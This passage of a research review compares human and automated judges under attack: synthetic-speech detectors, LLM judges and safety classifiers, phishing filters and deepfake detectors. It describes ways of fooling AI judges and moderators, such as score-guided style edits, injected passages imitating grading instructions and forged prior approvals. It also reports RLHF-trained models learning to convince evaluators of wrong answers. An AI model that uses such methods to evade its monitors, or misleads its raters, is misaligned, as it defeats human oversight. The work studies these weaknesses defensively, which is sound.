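| Listeners, real speech | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Detector, all recordings | 95.5% | 94.5% |

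The results don't quite support Müller and Choong's conclusion that people have grown more suspicious of everything but no worse at hearing the signs of synthesis. Added suspicion alone would have led listeners to call more of the fakes fake too, which would have raised their accuracy on synthetic speech. Instead, that accuracy fell slightly, while the share of real recordings they called fake rose from 27% to 36%. So listeners were worse at telling the two apart, probably because the fakes had improved. The game also played speech from hard-to-detect systems more often than from easy ones, and the real recordings may have been harder to recognize as real in 2026.

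The type of synthesis affects how well both people and the detector recognise fake speech, but in different ways. People did worst on speech from commercial products, recognising 61% of it as fake. This fits the idea of target alignment, since companies build these products to sound natural to customers. The detector did worst on two other types. It recognised 85% of speech from diffusion models, which start from noise and refine it in steps, and 84% of speech from models that produce sound piece by piece, as a language model produces text. People also found this last type difficult, recognising 66% of it.

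The detector's lead of more than 20 points may be smaller in other tests. The detector is the laboratory's own, its training data were partly internal, and most of the fakes come from published collections. Müller and Choong warn that detectors often do badly on synthesis systems that weren't covered in their training. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech.) But other comparisons also find detectors more accurate than people. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) cites earlier research on fake videos with sound in which detectors were right 87.5–97.5% of the time and people 63.3%.

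### Changing only the words

Nobody had tuned the fakes in the listening game to get past that detector. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2025) show in *What You Read Isn't What You Hear* how much such tuning can matter, even when the attacker doesn't alter the voice. They used the detector's score to guide word substitutions, the usual attack on text classifiers, in transcripts that a synthesiser then read out. The detector receives only the sound. The reworded speech is still synthetic, so the correct verdict doesn't change, as with machine-written text.

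The table shows how much of the synthetic speech each detector caught. The commercial detectors are anonymous, and their figures come from 100 transcripts per voice.

| Detector | Voice | Original wording | Altered wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST-2 (open) | Copy of Taylor Swift | 94% | 17% |
| AASIST-2 (open) | Copy of Oprah Winfrey | 99% | 79% |
| Commercial A | OpenAI voice | 95% | 32% |
| Commercial A | Coqui voice | 100% | 98% |
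| Commercial B | OpenAI voice | 100% | 96% |

According to the paper's abstract, the commercial detector fell from 100% to 32%, but the table gives 95%. Nguyen and colleagues found that commercial detector B, despite looking robust, tends to call everything fake, including much real speech.

The attack depended on fitting the words to the detector. When the researchers swapped one random word per transcript for a synonym, AASIST-2 misclassified at most 5.7% of the recordings. The comparison is a little unfair, because the fitted attack could change several words. The researchers also chose the transcripts for each detector using that detector's own scores, so the results don't show whether wording that fools one detector would fool another.

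Why the wording matters is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues point to a widely used training collection in which the synthetic recordings have more complex transcripts than the real ones, so detectors may have learned to associate complex wording with fakes. But in the experiments, more complex wording made detectors more likely to classify a recording as real. A simpler explanation is that changing the words changes the sounds, and the synthesiser leaves fewer traces in some sounds than in others. Attacks were indeed more successful when the two versions differed more acoustically.

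In the researchers' re-creation of a scam with a cloned celebrity voice, the caller's plea for help "immediately" became a plea for help "succinctly", and he said he was "in the convalescent" instead of in the hospital. After these changes, commercial detector A rated the lines as probably real. The researchers didn't play the results to people. A victim might put the odd English down to stress, or might hang up.

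## Language models as judges, compared with human raters

Collecting human verdicts on thousands of texts is slow and expensive, so researchers and companies often have a language model judge the texts instead. The judge may be an ordinary chatbot with grading instructions or a model trained only to grade. Such judges rank chatbots, select training data, filter incoming messages and count how often an attack makes a chatbot produce something harmful.

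### How a language model grades, and why its score can mislead

A *pointwise* judge reads a question and an answer and scores the answer, for example from 1 to 10. A *pairwise* judge reads two answers and picks the better one. The order of the answers can affect its choice, so researchers usually run each comparison in both orders. A safety judge reads a request and a response and labels the response harmful or harmless. Developers typically compare a judge's verdicts with people's on a sample of texts, then rely on the judge if the two mostly agree.

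Good agreement on a sample is no longer reassuring once someone chooses texts by their scores. Write a score as

s = q + e

where q is the quality that careful people would see in the answer and e is the judge's error. Suppose an attacker tries many versions of an answer that differ in style but are equally good. The version with the highest score is then the one with the largest error, and the whole gain is error. If the versions also differ in quality, some of the gain is real. It is about half if quality and error are unrelated and both follow bell curves of the same width.

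If a second judge's errors vary as widely as the first's, the share of the false gain that transfers equals, on average, the correlation between the two sets of errors. This correlation plays the same role as cos θ does for judges who weigh cues. An attacker who picks answers by a language model's score gains nothing, on average, with human readers whose errors are unrelated to the model's, but may well gain with another language model.

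Repeated attempts also work on judges that only answer yes or no. If a safety judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless responses as harmful, the chance of at least one such mistake in 100 independent responses is 63%. Some attacks make up to 10,000 attempts.

### Harmless responses counted as successful attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares safety judges with human labels. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open language models in five ways, from simply asking to automated attacks. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses that a judge called StrongREJECT had rated as harmful, using a scale from clear refusal to full compliance.

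People considered only 1,437 (22%) of these apparent successes harmful, so the rest were false alarms. The preprint swaps the percentages and calls the two groups "relatively balanced".

The researchers then gave four other safety judges a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

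This near-chance result is the "coin flip" of the title, but it applies only to responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged. Few of these were plain refusals, which any judge can recognise. If a judge correctly labels 900 plain refusals and 57% of 100 other responses, its overall accuracy is almost 96%. The high agreement with people in earlier studies and the near-chance result here can therefore both be correct.

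For measuring attacks, though, the flagged responses matter most, because they make up the reported success rate. One of the five methods, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request, collects up to 10,000 responses and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged responses are truly harmful and the judge's mistakes are independent, a set of five flagged responses will include at least one harmful response 71% of the time.

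Two of the attacks search for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the request. They differ mainly in that one uses a judge's verdicts to guide the search. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, a safety judge called JailJudge had an AUC of 0.64 for the unguided attack and 0.48, no better than guessing, for the guided one. This is what one would expect if the guided attack exploited errors that safety judges share.

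This evidence is weak, however, because the paper doesn't name the judge that guided the search, so it is unclear whether the attack was matched to JailJudge. The two values are also the highest and lowest among the attacks, and they come from only one judge and one model. Neither the judges' scores nor the human ratings rose consistently as the attacks progressed. If the search had been getting better at exploiting a judge, at least that judge's scores should have risen, although they had less room to rise because every response in the data had already passed StrongREJECT's threshold.

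The evidence for shared errors is better. One judge was right 59% of the time overall, but only 30% of the time on responses that all the other judges had got wrong. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, its accuracy on those responses would have stayed near 59%. Part of the drop may come from a shared bias, since judges that all tend to say "harmful" will all misjudge the same harmless responses. Either way, a panel of such judges offers little protection, and an attack that exploits one of them will probably work on the others but not on a person.

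The human labels also depend on a definition. Labellers decided whether the model had complied with the request, so they counted instructions as harmful even if the instructions would fail in practice. The labels still give the study a standard that doesn't come from the judges, which Rando and colleagues found missing from much of this research. A stricter definition would presumably leave even fewer true successes.

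### Edits chosen by the judge's score

Language models that grade answers tend to favour length and formatting, even when these don't improve the answer. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) built an attack that exploits such preferences. It chooses from eight kinds of edit, including padding, formatting, emojis, a more cheerful tone and an invented reference. In each round, an algorithm predicts which edit will raise the score most, a small language model makes the edit, and the judge scores the result. The attacker sees only the scores and stops after 25 rounds.

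Average gains were 1.35 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 1.36 for o3-mini, 1.73 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.91 for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.01 for Qwen3-235B. These averages seem to mix scores from 1 to 9 with pairwise verdicts on much narrower scales. On the nine-point scale alone, the average score rose from 6.4 to 8.5 on the AlpacaEval questions and from 6.1 to 8.5 on the Arena-Hard questions.

Yang and colleagues also tested simpler attacks, which show where the gains come from. The table gives the average gain on the nine-point scale.

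| Attack | AlpacaEval, factual | AlpacaEval, open-ended | Arena-Hard, factual | Arena-Hard, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite for clarity, no feedback | 1.38 | 0.90 | 2.17 | 1.25 |
| Repeated rewrites, best of 25 rounds | 1.86 | 1.09 | 3.02 | 1.66 |
| Random style edits, best of 25 rounds | 2.73 | 1.81 | 3.70 | 2.18 |
| Style edits chosen by the algorithm, best of 25 rounds | 2.85 | 1.85 | 3.82 | 2.27 |

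Learning which edits raise a judge's scores added only 0.04 to 0.12 points over random edits. A single rewrite for clarity, which required no knowledge of the judge, produced about half of the full gain. Most of the rest came from trying many edits and keeping the best, as with the persuasion techniques used against automated fact-checkers.

Even so, the finished answers were closely fitted to their judge. When Yang and colleagues gave successful answers to a different judge, few of them also scored higher with that judge. All five judges gave higher scores to longer answers and more italics, but special characters raised scores from Gemini and Qwen and lowered them from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

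Attacks fitted to other judges rarely worked on Qwen. But Qwen also had the largest gain from attacks fitted to itself, so the poor transfer must have more to do with fit than with Qwen being hard to fool. Answers fitted to Qwen worked comparatively well on other judges. Yang and colleagues suspect that some of those judges picked up Qwen's preferences because developers trained them on its output, but didn't test this.

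The study had no human raters. Yang and colleagues checked that the edits preserved meaning by asking GPT-5 and by measuring cosine similarity. GPT-5 gave most kinds of edit a similarity above 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1, but only 0.72 for invented references. Rewarding that edit is clearly wrong because it adds a falsehood, but rewarding a clearer rewrite may be right. People also like some kinds of formatting, so this experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would transfer to human raters. The study also didn't test the claim that people wouldn't notice the edits.

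One of the defences helps to show that the gain came from style. Without it, the attacked answers on AlpacaEval averaged 8.55 and the originals 6.35. When a language model rewrote every answer in a plain style before grading, the averages were 6.67 and 6.29. On Arena-Hard the difference almost disappeared. However, the attack had not been fitted to this defence.

How easily the judges were swayed also varied with the task. When they graded research papers instead of chatbot answers, the average score Qwen gave rose by only 0.49 points, compared with 1.96 for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.16 for Gemini.

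### The same attacks on eight judges

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges on identical attacks, using the same decision rules for each. The main subject was Jev, a commercial judge that returns only probabilities for questions its user has set in advance. Five others were general language models, two from OpenAI's GPT series and three from the GLM series. The remaining two, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, are small classifiers that Meta trained for filtering.

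The table shows the share of correctly flagged inputs that each judge let through after the attack. In *input moderation*, the judge has to stop harmful requests before they reach a chatbot.

| Task and attack | Jev | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Three GLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation: generic instructions and excuses | at most 1% | at most 6% | at most 6% | at most 6% |
| Moderation: asking only for a general explanation | 9% | 56% | 54% | 15–28% |
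| Phishing: forged approvals from earlier checks | 29% | 33% | 28% | 8–11% |

The effect of generic attacks differed little between the judges. Li, Huang and colleagues call the 6% effect on the GPT models small but real. However, when they sent the same unaltered inputs again, GPT-6 Astra changed its decision 7.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. They also argue that an effect smaller than a judge's own inconsistency means nothing, and by that rule the 6% is doubtful at best.

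The attack in the second row adds a sentence saying that the user wants only a general account of why someone might do the harmful thing. The researchers designed it to lower Jev's estimate of how severe the harm would be, but it worked about six times as often on the GPT models as on Jev. The language models had to answer the same questions as Jev, including the one about severity, so the attack was fitted to a questionnaire that all of these judges shared. The result is therefore not a clear case of a mismatched attack beating a matched one.

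The altered message may not be a valid modification either, because it asks for reasons rather than a method, so letting it through could be the right decision. As Li, Huang and colleagues point out, Jev seems to judge the harmful request inside the message, while the language models judge the answer that the message asks for. Whether the language models made a mistake depends on what a chatbot would write in response, which the study didn't measure.

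Jev resisted attacks on moderation, but it also flagged 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9–17% for the language models. A judge that is quick to label requests harmful will be harder to persuade otherwise.

The ranking changed on phishing emails. Even without an attack, Jev detected only 62% of them, about the same as the GPT models but fewer than the GLM models, which detected 77–81%. Forged approvals had never got a harmful request past Jev, but two of them together got through 18 of the 62 emails it had correctly flagged (29%, with a 95% interval of 18–40%). That interval is too wide to distinguish Jev from the GPT models, but the GLM judges were clearly more resistant. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that Jev does well when there is one clear thing to check, whereas phishing requires weighing the sender, links, urgency and tone together. This is plausible, but it rests on one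 task and one collection of emails.

The most successful attack in the study was a sentence claiming that the email was a training example. It made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing it had caught, but it had no effect on Jev and got at most 28% past any of the language models. The same sentence raised detection from 66% to 100% on Prompt Guard 2, whose task was to spot instructions hidden in data. Prompt Guard 2 had learned to treat remarks about the input, such as this one, as a sign of attack. In the two-judge model, the angle between Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2 is more than 90°, though they were doing different tasks.

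An attacker who could query the judges repeatedly got 5 of 50 harmful requests past Jev and 11 of 50 past GPT-6 Astra. This difference could be due to chance. The comparison is also biased in Jev's favour, because most of the phrases available to the attacker came from attacks on language models.

### An attack that worked on every judge tested

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, provide evidence against the strongest form of target alignment, in which an attack would work only on the judge it was fitted to. They took tasks with a good reference answer, added a poor answer, and tested whether 15 attacks could make language models overrate the poor one.

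The most successful attack combines several fixed passages that imitate instructions or grading output. Its text is the same for every judge, and the attacker receives no feedback. On translation tasks, it ranked first against all four judges in the main comparison. It raised the scores of 94.55% of poor answers, and in pairwise comparisons the judges failed to choose the reference answer 51.06% of the time.

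Attacks that used one model's internal workings or vocabulary to search for effective wording transferred poorly to other models. After correction for changes in answer quality, their average effect on the score was negative for all four judges. An attack that wasn't fitted to any one model, by contrast, worked on all four.

The likely reason is that a language model receives its grading instructions and the answer as one stream of text, so part of an answer can pass for an instruction. The attack is fitted to this weakness, which all four judges share, so its target is a whole class of judges. Someone marking a translation by hand would probably just find the extra passages strange, although Li, Xu and colleagues didn't test the attack on people.

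The success rates make the attacks look more effective than they were. The 94.55% counts any rise in score, however small, beyond what a change in quality would explain. By the same measure, GPT-5 has a success rate of 83% across seven attacks, but its scores rose by only about 1.2 points out of 10 on average. In pairwise comparisons, 51% means that the attack reduced the judges to chance, not below it.

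The judge's instructions also made a large difference. The table shows how often four judges failed to choose the reference translation under the combined attack, for each of three widely used sets of grading instructions.

| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 10% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 6% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 87% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% | 3% | 55% |

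With the Arena-Hard instructions, the attack was highly effective against Mistral but had almost no effect on the other three models. With the Google Vertex instructions, it also worked on Llama. The column averages of 20–27% are well below the 51% in the main comparison, which may reflect different settings. Either way, the attack is not guaranteed to work on every judge under every set of instructions. A judge is in effect a model together with its instructions, just as people in the deception experiment acted as different judges when they scored detail than when they judged honesty.

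Bigger or more specialised models were not reliably more resistant to attack. Across ten models and seven attacks, the average success rate was about 76% against both models trained for grading and general-purpose ones. The rate was lowest against JudgeLM-13B, at 62%, and reached 92% against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B.

Vulnerability also depended on the task. In pairwise comparisons, three attacks succeeded 74% of the time on average for summaries of computer code, but only 28–31% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that judges are harder to fool when a task has clear standards of correctness, which fits Jev's trouble with phishing. But this pattern can't be a general rule, because scores in the style experiment rose more on factual questions than on open-ended ones.

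Li, Xu and colleagues also tested a commercial grading service from Alibaba. Attacks that had worked on other models changed its scores only slightly. A search fitted to the service didn't produce a stable gain until the researchers also attached long irrelevant text. The score for an unchanged poor answer then moved between about 4 and 8 out of 10, rising and falling as the text got longer. The service seems to resist mismatched attacks but be vulnerable to a fitted one. However, this is a single example, and the changes in score may be due more to the service's instability than to the fit.

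### When training optimises for human approval

A language model can also be fitted to human judges. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings as a surrogate for the raters, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. This isn't strictly an attack, because nobody means to mislead anyone, but the reasoning about s = q + e still applies, with e now standing for the raters' mistakes.

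In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. They used reading-comprehension questions and programming problems with known correct answers, and gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was right. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs.

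In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead. For example, a program earned a reward only if it passed all its tests. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, the reward didn't depend on how well the models explained their answers, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. This is roughly the reverse of the earlier experiment, in which training for approval improved approval but not correctness.

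The time limit probably matters. Evaluators with an hour might have found more of the errors, much as viewers who weren't rushed could usually still name the animal in an altered photograph. But professional raters are often rushed too.

More seriously, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that the original code had major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and especially prone to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They corrected the bugs for one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute the general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

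The criticism concerns how the models were trained, not how people judged their answers. Even if it is right, the evaluators accepted more wrong answers, but from models that ordinary RLHF might not have produced. The figures of 24.1% and 18.3% would then show that training can make a model's mistakes harder for people to catch, but not how often this happens. One corrected experiment can't show how often it happens either. The criticism may also apply to the models rewarded for correctness, if they were trained with the same code.

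## When a filter and a person both judge

A phishing page imitates a real website, such as a bank's login page, so that visitors type in their passwords. Usually a filter checks the page first, and if the filter lets it through, the visitor decides whether to trust it. The attacker gains nothing unless the page fools both.

### Which judge to aim for

The numbers in this table are invented. The "both" column multiplies the two columns before it, which assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent. The last column assumes that the attacker can privately test ten versions of the page on the filter and use one that passes, and that each version has an independent chance of passing.

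| Page | Passes the filter | Convinces the person | Both | Both, after ten private tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the filter | 90% | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Compromise | 70% | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Fitted to the person | 20% | 80% | 16% | 71% |

Without testing, the compromise is the best choice. Compared with the page fitted to the filter, it is about a fifth less likely to pass the filter but twice as likely to convince the person. It does at least as well overall even if the filter's and the person's mistakes aren't independent. In the worst case, the 30% of compromise pages that the filter blocks would all have convinced someone, which leaves 30% that succeed. The page fitted to the filter can't succeed more than 30% of the time, because it convinces only 30% of people.

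If an attacker can privately test pages against the filter, the page fitted to the person becomes the best choice. The attacker can make up for a low pass rate with the filter by trying repeatedly, but can rarely practice on the victim. When attackers can test a filter freely, detecting the attack therefore depends mostly on the person.

### Altered pages in front of people

Researchers who attack phishing filters usually test only whether a page gets past the filter. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) also tested whether such pages still convince people. They trained a filter that analyzes a page's code, which caught 98% of phishing pages and wrongly blocked 4% of legitimate ones. They then altered phishing pages in four ways and kept those that passed the filter.

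The 470 participants, all in the United States, each looked at 15 screenshots and knew that the study was about phishing. Half saw legitimate pages mixed with unaltered phishing pages. The other half saw legitimate pages mixed with the altered phishing pages and with real phishing pages that had got past a commercial filter. The last column shows how many of the explanations analysed by the researchers mentioned the alteration.

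| Phishing pages | Spotted by people | Explanations naming the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% | – |
| Typos added to the text | 85% | 69 of 93 |
| Small images added at the bottom | 50–56% | 8 of 61 |
| Password visible as the user types it | 50–56% | 11 of 137 |
| New background image | 50–56% | 3 of 89 |
| Real pages that passed a commercial filter | 63% | – |

Three of the four alterations reduced the page's credibility little or not at all, though the data can't exclude a moderate reduction. For the visible password, the paper's regression is compatible with anything from a 2-point decrease to an 11-point increase in the share of people who spotted the page. Typos were a bad choice for the attacker, since only 15% of people accepted those pages. Without the user study, all four alterations would have looked like equally good attacks.

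The size of a change mattered less than which cue it affected. Hardly any participants mentioned a new background, even though it changes much of the screen, but a few wrong letters were enough to reveal that a page was phishing. When participants explained why they thought a page was phishing, they mentioned the text more than anything else (38% of explanations).

Yuan and colleagues also conclude that real evasive pages are easier to recognise than unaltered ones. But the evasive pages weren't altered versions of the same pages. Other people made them, and the pages imitated only eight of the study's 15 brands, so they may have been worse imitations.

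The kind of filter may matter too. The commercial one compares a page's appearance with the pages of known brands, and blocks a page that looks like PayPal's but isn't. That resemblance also convinces the visitor. An attacker who blurs the logo to get past this filter makes the page less convincing, so in the two-judge model the angle between the judges is more than 90°. The filter that reads code depends mostly on things visitors never notice, so its angle with the visitor is closer to 90°.

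Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, also used pages that had evaded a commercial detector of this visual kind. Their 126 participants, mostly German speakers, thought they were taking a survey about website content. They saw 18 phishing pages and two legitimate ones, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each screenshot showed "a webpage of a popular brand".

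The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five about 4.5. These ratings probably overstate how many people would have typed in a password. Someone might agree with the statement just because they recognise the Netflix logo. The researchers also chose the 18 pages to cover a range of difficulty, although most of the hundreds available were poor imitations that people would probably have suspected.

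Participants saw the most convincing pages first, an order chosen to avoid raising suspicion. Ratings fell towards the end, and the crudest Netflix imitation averaged about 3, but the order makes it impossible to tell how much of the fall came from growing suspicion and how much from worse pages. People with a strong interest in IT were no more sceptical than others about the first four pages, but clearly more sceptical about the last ten.

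The study can't show whether evasion made the pages less credible, because it had no unaltered pages for comparison. No one knows whether the people who made the pages were trying to evade the detector. They may just have been careless in a way that happened to help.

In both studies, familiarity with a brand made people slightly worse at spotting imitations of it. Familiarity seemed to help with cloned voices, but those listeners had been asked to compare two recordings, whereas someone who logs in to the same site every day may barely look at the page.

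*A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) studied messages at five companies that had evaded every security layer before their recipients reported them. People therefore catch some of what filters miss, but a collection of reported emails can't show how much, because it leaves out the ones that fooled everybody.

Attackers can also fit a message to its reader. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a language model used public social media data to write emails aimed at particular individuals. Seventy participants rated these emails as significantly less suspicious than real phishing emails of the same kind. This result covers only human judgment, and the emails would still have to get past a filter.

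### When the person sees the machine's verdict

A filter could also show people its verdict and leave the decision to them. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this with deepfakes, videos in which a neural network has swapped or altered a face. Participants estimated how likely a video was to be fake, saw the estimate from the model that had won a large detection contest, and could then revise their answer.

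On 50 videos sampled from the contest, 304 recruited participants were right 66% of the time and the model was right 80% of the time. People and the model made different mistakes. People recognised 75% of the real videos but only 57% of the fakes, while the model did about as well on the real videos and caught 84% of the fakes.

According to *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), participants who had seen the model's answer were right 73% of the time. On the same videos, the model alone scored 80%, so the average person with its help did worse than the model. The paper instead compares the 73% with 65%, the model's accuracy on the full set of 4,000 contest videos, and concludes that cooperation between people and machines works best. Groh and colleagues do say that the combination beats either judge alone, but they presumably mean the participants' answers averaged over many people.

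Wrong predictions from the model often made participants less accurate. The model's clearest errors were giving a deepfake of Kim Jong-un a 2% chance of being fake and one of Vladimir Putin an 8% chance. Most participants did better than the model on the political videos, perhaps because they knew something about the leaders, while the model had only pixels. They could lose that advantage if shown a confident wrong prediction.

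Nobody had fitted these videos to the model, but an attacker could. If people see the model's verdict, an attack that fools the model can also mislead them, even if they wouldn't notice its changes themselves. The model's mistakes and the people's mistakes are then no longer independent, so the attack gets past both more often than the product of their separate pass rates suggests.

A lie-detection experiment gives an idea of how large this effect might be. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged statements with advice from one of two models. The better model had an AUC of 0.90, and people using it reached 0.76. The other was close to guessing, at 0.54, and people using it reached 0.57. An attack that made the first model as bad as the second might therefore bring its users close to chance too. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment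 had no attacker, and people might notice if the model's advice suddenly got worse.

In *Learning to Lie* (2025), 25 human teams had an AI assistant that behaved normally for ten rounds and then worked against them for fifteen. The assistant planned its attack using a model of how the team would respond. For 12 teams this was a cognitive model based on earlier research, and for 13 it was a machine-learning model.

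Both groups scored lower than predicted from their first ten rounds, but the drop was statistically significant only with the machine-learning model, which also did significantly more damage than the cognitive model. This looks like target alignment, with a team as the target and the learned model as its surrogate. But the groups were small and, unlike someone sending phishing emails, the attacker had complete control of the adviser.

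### How to combine the verdicts

*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) tested 200 people and 95 detectors on two collections of videos. In the second collection, volunteers had filmed themselves at home with their phones. The study combined judgements by giving more weight to judges who were more accurate on other videos.

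| Accuracy | Standard test videos | Home videos |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74% | 78% |
| Average detector | 61% | 54% |
| People combined | 89% | 93% |
| Detectors combined | 87% | 61% |
| People and detectors combined | 94% | 92% |

People's mistakes were mostly fakes they missed, while the detectors' mistakes were mostly real videos they flagged as fake. Combining their judgments helped on the standard videos, where both groups did well and made different mistakes. On the home videos, the detectors did so poorly that adding their judgments didn't improve accuracy, although it eliminated the few mistakes people had made with high confidence.

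This study had no attacker either, and its way of combining verdicts would be easy to exploit. It averages the people's estimate that a video is fake with the detectors' estimate, giving each equal weight:

p = ½ (p of people + p of detectors)

The video counts as fake if p, the combined estimate from the people and the detectors, is above 0.5. An attacker who gets the detectors' estimate down to 0 succeeds, because p can't exceed 0.5 even if every person is certain the video is fake. If either the people or the detectors could reject the video alone, the attacker would have to fool both.

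That rule leads to more false alarms. In the phishing study, the filter wrongly blocked 4% of legitimate pages and people wrongly suspected about 14%. If those mistakes are independent, the filter and people together would turn away about 17% of legitimate pages.

### A second judge with different cues

Adding a second judge that relies on different cues should stop attacks fitted only to the first. People and programs often use different cues, even when their verdicts agree. In *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026), 89 people judged videos reduced to moving points of light on a face. Their verdicts agreed with a program's somewhat more often than chance on 40 videos, but their accuracy did not vary with the two features that mattered most to the program. An attack on those two features would probably not have changed the people's verdicts.

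An attacker who learns of the second judge will fit the page to both. The two-judge model showed that this need not be much harder, even if the judges share no cues. The pages with new backgrounds worked on both judges, although nobody had tried to make them appeal to people. So using judges that rely on different cues protects mainly against attackers who don't know about the second judge.

A second judge would be better if its cues conflicted with the first judge's, so that every change that helped an attack with one judge hurt it with the other. The visual filter is an example. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) makes a similar case for a detector that checks how a page's elements fit together, arguing that this is hard to change without damaging how the page looks or works. The detector stayed largely accurate on pages altered by an existing attack method, but that method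 wasn't fitted to it, so the test is weak evidence of how well the detector would handle an attacker who has studied it.

Attackers can also avoid the conflict by not imitating a brand. A page that just offers free gift cards gives a visual filter nothing to compare it with, but it may still convince somebody.

### Secret judges and random ones

Keeping a filter secret makes it harder to fit a page to it. In the invented example, losing the private tests cuts the attacker's best result from 71% to 42%. There is little direct evidence on how long a filter stays secret. Draganovic and colleagues mention that researchers cracked Google's filter for phishing pages in 2016. The copied Amazon and Google classifiers also show that an attacker may need only a classifier's answers, which a filter reveals whenever it blocks a page or lets it through.

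*MemoPhishAgent* (2026), which presents a phishing detector, assumes that attackers understand common detection strategies and adjust their pages accordingly, which seems sensible. Limiting how often an attacker can test a page is probably more useful than hiding how the filter works, since a limit of 50 queries completely stopped one of the attacks on news classifiers. The human judge's criteria can't be hidden, because everyone knows roughly what makes a login page look right.

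Choosing the judge at random has even less evidence behind it, because none of these phishing or deepfake studies tested it. The argument for it is only arithmetic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a page fitted to filter A passes A 90% of the time and filter B 20%. If a coin toss picks the filter, the page passes 55% of the time. But an attacker who knows about the coin toss will send a compromise page that passes each filter 70% of the time. If every page had to pass both filters, the compromise page would get through 49% of the time, assuming the filters' mistakes are independent. Random choice therefore makes sense only when running both filters is too expensive or causes too many false alarms.

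Choosing the filter at random can also help an attacker who tries again. A page that A always blocks and B always passes would never get past A alone, but if a coin toss picks the filter for each submission, the page has an 88% chance of getting through at least once in three tries. To prevent this, the defender would have to send the same page to the same filter every time, and even then the attacker could make small changes so that the page counts as new.

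The closest experimental evidence is the image detector that randomly switched off parts of a network, which made attacks harder but didn't stop them.

### Warning people

Warnings have been studied the most, with mixed results. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed people in Britain five clips of Tom Cruise. Without a warning, 32.9% of those who saw a deepfake among the clips noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only real clips. In a third group, who were told that at least one clip was fake, only 21.6% picked the deepfake and no other clip.

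The last figure is close to the 20% expected from guessing among five clips because nearly half of that group picked more than one clip, which counted as wrong whichever clips they chose. Of those who picked a single clip, about four in ten chose the right one, twice the rate expected from guessing. The warned group could therefore tell the clips apart to some extent, but many of them also became suspicious of real ones.

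Other studies found the same problem. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) found that advice on spotting fakes helped people catch more of them but also led them to reject more real photographs, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Groh and colleagues' participants became more likely to call a video fake with each one they saw, without becoming more accurate overall. People seem to lower their threshold for suspicion more than they learn to tell real from fake.

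Examples and feedback help slightly more. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, listeners who first heard examples of synthetic speech had an AUC of 0.76, against 0.74 for those who had not. *Fooling the Mind Twice* reports gains of 5 and 9 percentage points when people reassessed videos after corrective feedback, though some of the gain may come from remembering particular clips. Their confidence was still about 12 points higher than their accuracy.

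A lower threshold can be worthwhile when a missed fake does much more harm than a false alarm. But people rarely visit phishing pages, so staying suspicious is tiring. Suppose one page in 100 is phishing, and people spot 51% of the phishing pages and wrongly suspect 14% of the rest, as they did in the phishing study. Then only about one in 28 of the pages they suspect is phishing, and they might well stop paying attention. *TraceScope* (2026) cites research in which users often ignored or misread warnings, even after training.

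Warnings about a particular page avoid this if the detector behind them is good. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment with 865 people in which a more accurate detector led to better-calibrated trust, and people who relied on the detector more were better at avoiding phishing sites.

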